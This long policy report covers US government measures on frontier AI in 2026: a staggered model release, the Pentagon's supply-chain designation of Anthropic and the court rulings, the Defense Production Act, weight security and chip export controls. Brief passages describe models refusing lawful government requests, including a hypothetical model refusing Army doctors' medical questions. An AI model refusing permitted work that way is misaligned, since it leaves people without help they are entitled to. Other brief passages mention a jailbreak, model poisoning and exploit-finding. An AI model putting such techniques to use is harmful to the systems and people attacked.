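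On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of customers access to Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, and two cheaper versions. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI's own tests put Sol below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack in two web browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit without help.

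It is unclear how much control officials had over the customer list. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI later described a looser arrangement in which it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The two descriptions could refer to the same practice if OpenAI always followed the feedback.

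CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

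### What the companies could have refused

Press reports said the government had given permission for the preview to end. A White House official rejected this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
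| What the government did | Asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, then sent a binding letter | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| Whether the company could lawfully refuse | The request, yes. The letter, only by winning in court | Yes |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then listed organisations with Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| How long the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |

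Anthropic was free to refuse the request it received on the afternoon of 12 June, but by its own account the binding letter followed about four hours later. It could then apply for a licence, sue or comply, and ignoring the letter would have exposed it to criminal penalties. The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to go public.

OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, because no licence requirement applied and the voluntary testing framework did not yet exist. But Fable 5 was still offline that day, and OpenAI had to assume that officials could send it a similar letter. It too had filed confidentially for a share listing, on 8 June, according to the Miami Herald. A two-week delay would do much less harm than an order with no end date. One person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created a "de-facto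 licensing regime" because companies would no longer defy the White House.

A company that expects government contracts and goodwill has reasons to cooperate besides fear of a letter, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI's delay was legally voluntary, but that word poorly describes the choice the company faced two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

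In June an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could harden its own systems. This explains why officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. But they never published a measure of "Mythos level", and they did not always seem to apply the rule. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, on 22 June, it met far less resistance than Anthropic had, even though Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described the model as a rival to Mythos.

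Critics told Fortune that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials favour some companies over others. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. Favouritism was easy to suspect in Anthropic's case because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, but Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

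Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days earlier. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

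### How much time a restriction buys

A limit on a closed model matters only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, a slightly longer lag than Haigh cited. By that estimate, an open-weight model would match Fable 5's launch-day cyber capability between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

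The suspension covered 19 days, or about a tenth, of that period. OpenAI's preview covered 6 or 7% of the equivalent period for GPT-5.6. A ban with no end date would have delayed attackers by about half a year. After that, they could use an open-weight model, and the ban would mainly affect customers who obey the law. These delays are rough upper limits, because the lag is an average across tests and a determined attacker might steal the weights or find a serious jailbreak sooner.

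OpenAI's preview gave defenders a head start, since chosen partners could use Sol to search their own software for two weeks before its public release. The order against Anthropic took Mythos 5 away from defenders, most of whom had no access for at least two weeks. This loss of access would have been justified if government agencies had used the time to close serious gaps in their own networks, the purpose the official gave Axios.

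The Amazon jailbreak is a special case because Kimi K2.7 could already find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The lag for those abilities was therefore zero, and the suspension did not delay access to them.

Restrictions also have drawbacks abroad. The order treated Britain and Japan like China, and foreign customers learned that Washington could, without notice, switch off a model they relied on. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Anthropic also can no longer monitor a customer's use once that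 customer moves from Fable 5 to a downloaded model.

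## Contract terms, supplier exclusion and emergency production powers

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was already in court with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of Claude. A government can set terms with a supplier in three ways. It can bargain like any other customer and buy elsewhere if it dislikes the offer. It can exclude the supplier from public work, and may also stop other contractors from using the supplier's products in their public work. Or it can compel the supplier to deliver under emergency laws written for wartime industry.

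At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised three possibilities with Anthropic: failure to agree contract terms, exclusion as a supplier, and compelled supply. A supplier that fails to agree terms loses one customer. If it is excluded, it may lose many more, because companies that sell to the government will drop its products to protect their own contracts. If it is compelled to supply, it keeps the sale but cannot refuse it.

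### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and rests mostly on undisputed facts.

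Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include wording similar to "all lawful uses".

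The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not decide how the military may use its product. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and commanders answer to elected leaders, while a company's executives do not. A phrase like "mass surveillance" is also open to interpretation, and the parties may not have time to settle its meaning during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

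Anthropic based its argument mainly on what its models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Anthropic thought "lawful" was too weak a test because legislators had not considered AI's abilities when they wrote existing laws. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

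Both arguments are reasonable, and neither required more than letting the contract end. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that many other vendors had never raised them. If so, the Pentagon could have bought from one of those vendors instead.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

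The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

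Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law. According to Jones Walker, Anthropic had to challenge one in a California district court and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, so it stayed in force throughout the spring and summer. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

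### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity was the easiest issue to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

The designation rested on section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement law covering the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not a covert act.

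The government's factual case had also narrowed by then. Its main evidence was a four-page memo, dated three days after the public announcement, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon had a model, the company could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what users typed. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. In the end the government agreed that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and objected only that it did not trust the company.

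Lin also found procedural faults. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while negotiating the contract. The law also requires officials to consider milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that they had.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In April, according to news reports, the NSA had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, and Lin saw no explanation for why officials would work so closely with a company they suspected of sabotage. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

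### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second designation rested on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

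The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as meaning to arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, the supplier's motives don't matter, and Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty" and accepted that Anthropic did it with "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported.

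Katsas then considered whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable. Claude had refused requests from government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

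Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The operation was reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the raid when talking to a software vendor, but nobody had tried to stop Claude from being used. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

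According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority could still uphold the designation on this evidence because it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, not whether Claude was likely to fail. It also resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

Section 4713 also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The majority also doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion.

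Officials must normally also give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before designating it. They can delay this for an urgent security reason, and the majority accepted the urgency because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March but did not see the written determination until 19 March, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). The majority treated any procedural fault as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under that reasoning, suppliers have the least protection when an official has already made up his mind, even though a fair hearing matters most in those cases.

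Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would limit "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and this list begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a national security threat.

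The dissent has the better reading of the list. If any deliberate change to a product's function counted as manipulation, the word "maliciously" would be redundant, because the statute would already cover a supplier who adds an unwanted function without meaning harm. The majority's best reply is that Congress also used "manipulate" in the part of the definition about effects, where the word doesn't always suggest bad intent. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older defence law has "an adversary", but that phrase only determines who can pose a risk, and the judges disagreed about which acts count.

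### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General phrase at the end of the list of acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Agencies that can use it | The Pentagon | Agencies across the government |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required unless the need is urgent |
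| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck the designation down | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

The statutory wording explains why the courts reached different results on supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

It does not explain the disagreement about free speech, where the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the two and attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. The court pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays on AI safety.

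Good evidence supports each view. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract term. That supports the D.C. Circuit's view, although the dispute had already been in the press for weeks. Michael's memo supports Lin's view because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

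On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

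By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, counting three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Requests for full-court review usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because the issues are new, one judge dissented and a California court reached a conflicting result.

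The surviving designation is much narrower than Hegseth's social media post. It can bar a contractor from using Claude to perform a Pentagon contract, but not necessarily in its accounts department or for other customers. Contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, Steptoe reported. Many contractors may drop Claude anyway, because it is hard to prove that nobody used a general-purpose tool on a particular job. Anthropic told Lin that losing all its federal and defence-contractor business could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

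### How far the broader reading reaches

Three imaginary suppliers help to show what the majority's reading of section 4713 would cover.

A company that makes payroll software for the Army and updates it over the internet could "manipulate" the software, because an update can change what it does. If the company can also suspend the service when a customer doesn't pay, it could "deny" the Army its use. National Law Review draws both conclusions from the ruling. Such a company has more control over its product than Anthropic has over a copy of Claude on a military network. Its main protection is that the defence secretary must find its exclusion necessary for national security, and the D.C. Circuit examined that finding lightly. On Henderson's reading, exclusion would require a risk of something like a hidden, harmful update.

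Suppose Army doctors ask another supplier's model how a nerve agent damages the body, and it refuses this lawful task because the question resembles one about making weapons. This is the majority's central case, since the developer trained the model to be cautious. An unexpected refusal could delay treatment, but the Pentagon could reduce that danger without excluding any supplier by testing the model on medical questions before giving it to doctors. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could exclude any of them.

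The hardest case is a company that sells satellite images under a contract that forbids using them to track journalists. The company cannot tell how the Pentagon uses the images. If an officer breaks the rule, it can sue or decline to renew. Nothing in its product could fail during an operation, so the company should fall outside even the broad definition. The majority's reasoning supports this, because Katsas relied on Anthropic being "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training. But if the company could cut off access over a breach, its position would be much like the payroll supplier's.

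Anthropic's position depends on which of these companies it most resembles. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. On those facts, it resembles the satellite company. The D.C. Circuit focused on what Anthropic could build into Claude before delivery, which makes Anthropic more like the supplier whose model refuses a task. The outcome of a full rehearing could depend on this difference as much as on the meaning of "manipulate".

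### NSPM-11's contract clauses

Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were undecided. It lets agencies pursue some of the same aims through contracts, without having to call a supplier a security risk.

One provision directs agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The word "capability" makes this stricter than requiring a promise not to interfere, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off. The surest way to comply is to put a copy of the model inside a government network and let officials decide when to replace it.

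According to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already worked this way, so the provision would have addressed the Pentagon's original fear of a shutdown during a battle. The provision covers trained refusals less well, because a model that already tends to refuse certain tasks at delivery has not been changed or disabled since. An agency that wants a model without such refusals has to request that separately and test for it.

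The memorandum also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Officials can terminate a contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default applies when the supplier has failed to do what it promised, and it can leave the supplier owing money and count against it in later bids. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for work already done.

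Crowell & Moring reads this provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that keeps to a limit its contract allows has not defaulted, so convenience would usually be the proper ground for termination. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" also suggest that one refusal in one negotiation should not be enough. Termination for convenience ends the government's own contract but does not by itself stop other contractors from using the product. It is therefore more like losing a customer than a supply-chain exclusion, although losing every defence and intelligence agency at once would still hurt a supplier badly.

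### The Defense Production Act

Excluding a supplier is of little use to a government that needs its product. Congress passed the Defense Production Act for that situation in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Two of the Act's powers matter most for AI.

The priority power lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. If the Army needs radios, for example, its order can be filled before an airline's earlier one. The government still pays, and wilful refusal is a crime. The regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply.

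Both exceptions would have mattered if Hegseth had carried out his threat. If he had ordered the existing Claude Gov without the two limits, Anthropic could have replied that the limits were regular terms of sale, since its policy for the Pentagon had always included them. The government could have answered that such terms cover things like price and delivery, not what the military does with its purchase. If he had instead ordered a retrained Claude that refused nothing, Anthropic could have said that it sold no such model. No court had to decide these questions because officials chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

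Lin saw the threat to use the Act as evidence against the government. Using it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, but days later Hegseth called the company a danger to national security. The two positions are logically consistent, because a product can be valuable while its supplier's terms make it unreliable. A fear of sabotage is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months during a war.

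The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to answer questions about their ability to meet defence needs. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. The power only loosely fit this use, because officials wanted to learn about the dangers of a commercial product as well as industry's capacity to supply the military. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

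The Act did not change. A president could again use it to require developers to provide information, for instance about powerful models they keep for internal use. Disclosing those models is voluntary under EO 14409. Developers would still not need permission to train or release a model.

Both powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them many times. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an order issued to an AI company after that date would require a later extension.

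## Protecting models and chips from foreign acquisition

A rival state can acquire frontier AI without the American developer's consent by stealing a model's weights or copying some of its abilities through distillation. It can also train its own model on American chips, which it may buy, smuggle or rent in another country. US agencies address theft and distillation mainly by offering developers help, and they control access to chips through export law.

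| Route | What the rival gains | Who responds | Main instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing weights | A finished model | NSA, Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence | Voluntary partnerships under NSPM-11 |
| Distillation | Part of a model's ability | The same agencies, and the developers themselves | The same partnerships, and bans on suspicious accounts |
| Buying or smuggling chips | Hardware to train and run models | Commerce Department, Justice Department | Export licences, a trade blacklist, prosecutions |
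| Renting chips abroad | The use of that hardware | Commerce Department, directed by the Treasury and the National Security Council | The remote-access rule of November 2026 |

Chip controls limit what a rival can do with a model it has already copied. A spy agency that stole a model's weights could run a few copies on a modest number of chips, which might be enough for hacking, but it would need far more to offer the model to a whole army or economy. Distillation also takes chips, although fewer than training a model from scratch.

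### Stealing weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet. A lack of public reports of theft is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe. Employees are known to have taken related secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking files on the company's AI chips and data centres.

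Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the standard reference on the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels (SL), which correspond roughly to these attackers:

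| Level | Strongest attacker the developer can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services |

Developers do not publish their security level. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few were starting on parts of SL4. If that guess is about right, most developers could not stop a serious attempt by a leading intelligence service.

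*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with state resources and "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Such an attacker might recruit an engineer, tamper with a server before delivery or use a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Besides repairing known flaws quickly, the developer has to design its systems so that the model weights stay inside them even if one defence fails.

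Because model weights are large files, limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them can slow theft. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. A thief could copy them in under half an hour over a link of ten gigabits a second. If the only link out carried one megabit a second, copying them would take about six months, but the link could still carry some 20,000 words of answers every second. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs much more capacity than that, and adding capacity would also make theft faster.

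Security at this level also slows research. An intelligence agency can isolate its most sensitive network, but a developer's staff change and test the weights every day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want standards that account for productivity and that developers can update. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for reaching SL5 anyway, partly because AI models will give weaker attackers better tools. AISI's Zero Energy results support this point, because a criminal group with such a model may soon manage attacks that RAND expected only from states.

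The methods a company discovers for training better models are also worth stealing. RAND calls these "algorithmic insights", has extended its security levels to cover them, and counts 44 ways to obtain them. They are harder to protect than model weights because many people know them, and an engineer who changes jobs can remember a training method but not two terabytes of weights.

### The partnerships in NSPM-11

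The White House gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 lists the kinds of help the agencies may offer. The most obvious is threat intelligence. If the NSA learns from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a particular data centre, it can warn the owner, provided someone at the company is cleared to hear the details.

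Agencies can also help companies vet applicants by checking their names against intelligence files, which only a government can do. This could catch a planted employee, but an innocent engineer could also be denied a job because of a family connection in China. The memorandum sets no rules for telling applicants about an agency's warning or letting them answer it.

In joint red-team exercises, government specialists and company staff attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. This is probably the fastest way for a developer to learn how a state would attack its systems, since few private testers have worked with an intelligence service's best tools. The memorandum also covers the physical and digital security of data centres, research that companies cannot do alone, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

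None of this binds a company. RAND has compared four ways to govern AI security: standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with shared intelligence and expertise. NSPM-11 is closest to self-regulation. That approach suits developers that already want better security but lack the knowledge, and does nothing about those that would rather spend the money on training. The federal-use programme would put more pressure on these developers without requiring a general licensing law, because the government could refuse to buy from companies below a certain level of security.

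### Distillation

The memorandum calls for the partnerships to cover "malicious distillation attacks" but does not define them. Distillation usually counts as malicious when someone breaks the model owner's terms, hides their identity, or acts for a rival state.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. A developer can see the accounts and the questions but not the other company's training run, so it can't easily tell how much that company gained. Intelligence agencies may be able to learn about the training run, which is the best reason to involve them.

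A developer can defend against distillation by looking for many accounts that ask similar questions in bulk, checking customers' identities, sharing its findings with competitors and hiding the model's written reasoning, which makes good training material. It cannot stop distillation completely while it sells the model's answers to the public. Officials could reduce the opportunity further by restricting who may buy access, but the order against Fable 5 showed that such restrictions affect many legitimate customers.

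### Chip sales and smuggling

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with several reversals. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider licence applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were preparing stricter rules and thought Trump agreed with them, until Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, phoned Trump and recommended the sales.

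Under the H200 licences, the maker may send China no more than half as much of the chip's computing power as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter's licence application must list remote users linked to China, Russia and several other countries. Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee for the government, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

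The approvals have not opened the Chinese market. Lawfare noted that Beijing both approved and restricted imports of the same chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said in November it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

Smuggling is the best-documented of the four routes, because some of the people involved have pleaded guilty. In an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, and a Houston company and its owner admitted to smuggling. In a much larger case that is still open, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast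 Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro itself is not named in the case, according to Fortune (2026).

### Megaspeed and rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent computing time on them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

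Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was among the biggest buyers. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to figures from Bloomberg and The Next Web in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Its agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

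Commerce then took another 17 months to add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and usually do not get one. The listing came on 23 November 2026, about two weeks after news broke that Jensen Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect the former executive of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls groundless, and the attorney general has said investigators have reached no conclusion. The department also listed six linked companies. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that these were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025.

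Megaspeed says it obeys export law. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged it. The company is suspected of moving chips into China without a licence, which would have been smuggling, and of renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, which may well have been lawful at the time.

Officials and former officials disagree about how much effect Megaspeed's listing will have. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls under Biden, says it will barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips because Commerce left out a designation that covers foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, which would mean the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

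### The remote-access rule

BIS closed much of the rental gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it also covers a data centre that already has the chips and takes on such customers later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

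"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on many thousands. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two linked buildings. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, because training requires them to exchange results constantly, but they could run a finished model for customers.

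The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. It also formally removes the Biden administration's export classification for model weights.

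BIS will decide licence applications under the rule case by case (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026), so the rule is not a ban, and its effect depends on how many licences officials grant. Officials do not all want the same thing. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for failing to list Megaspeed.

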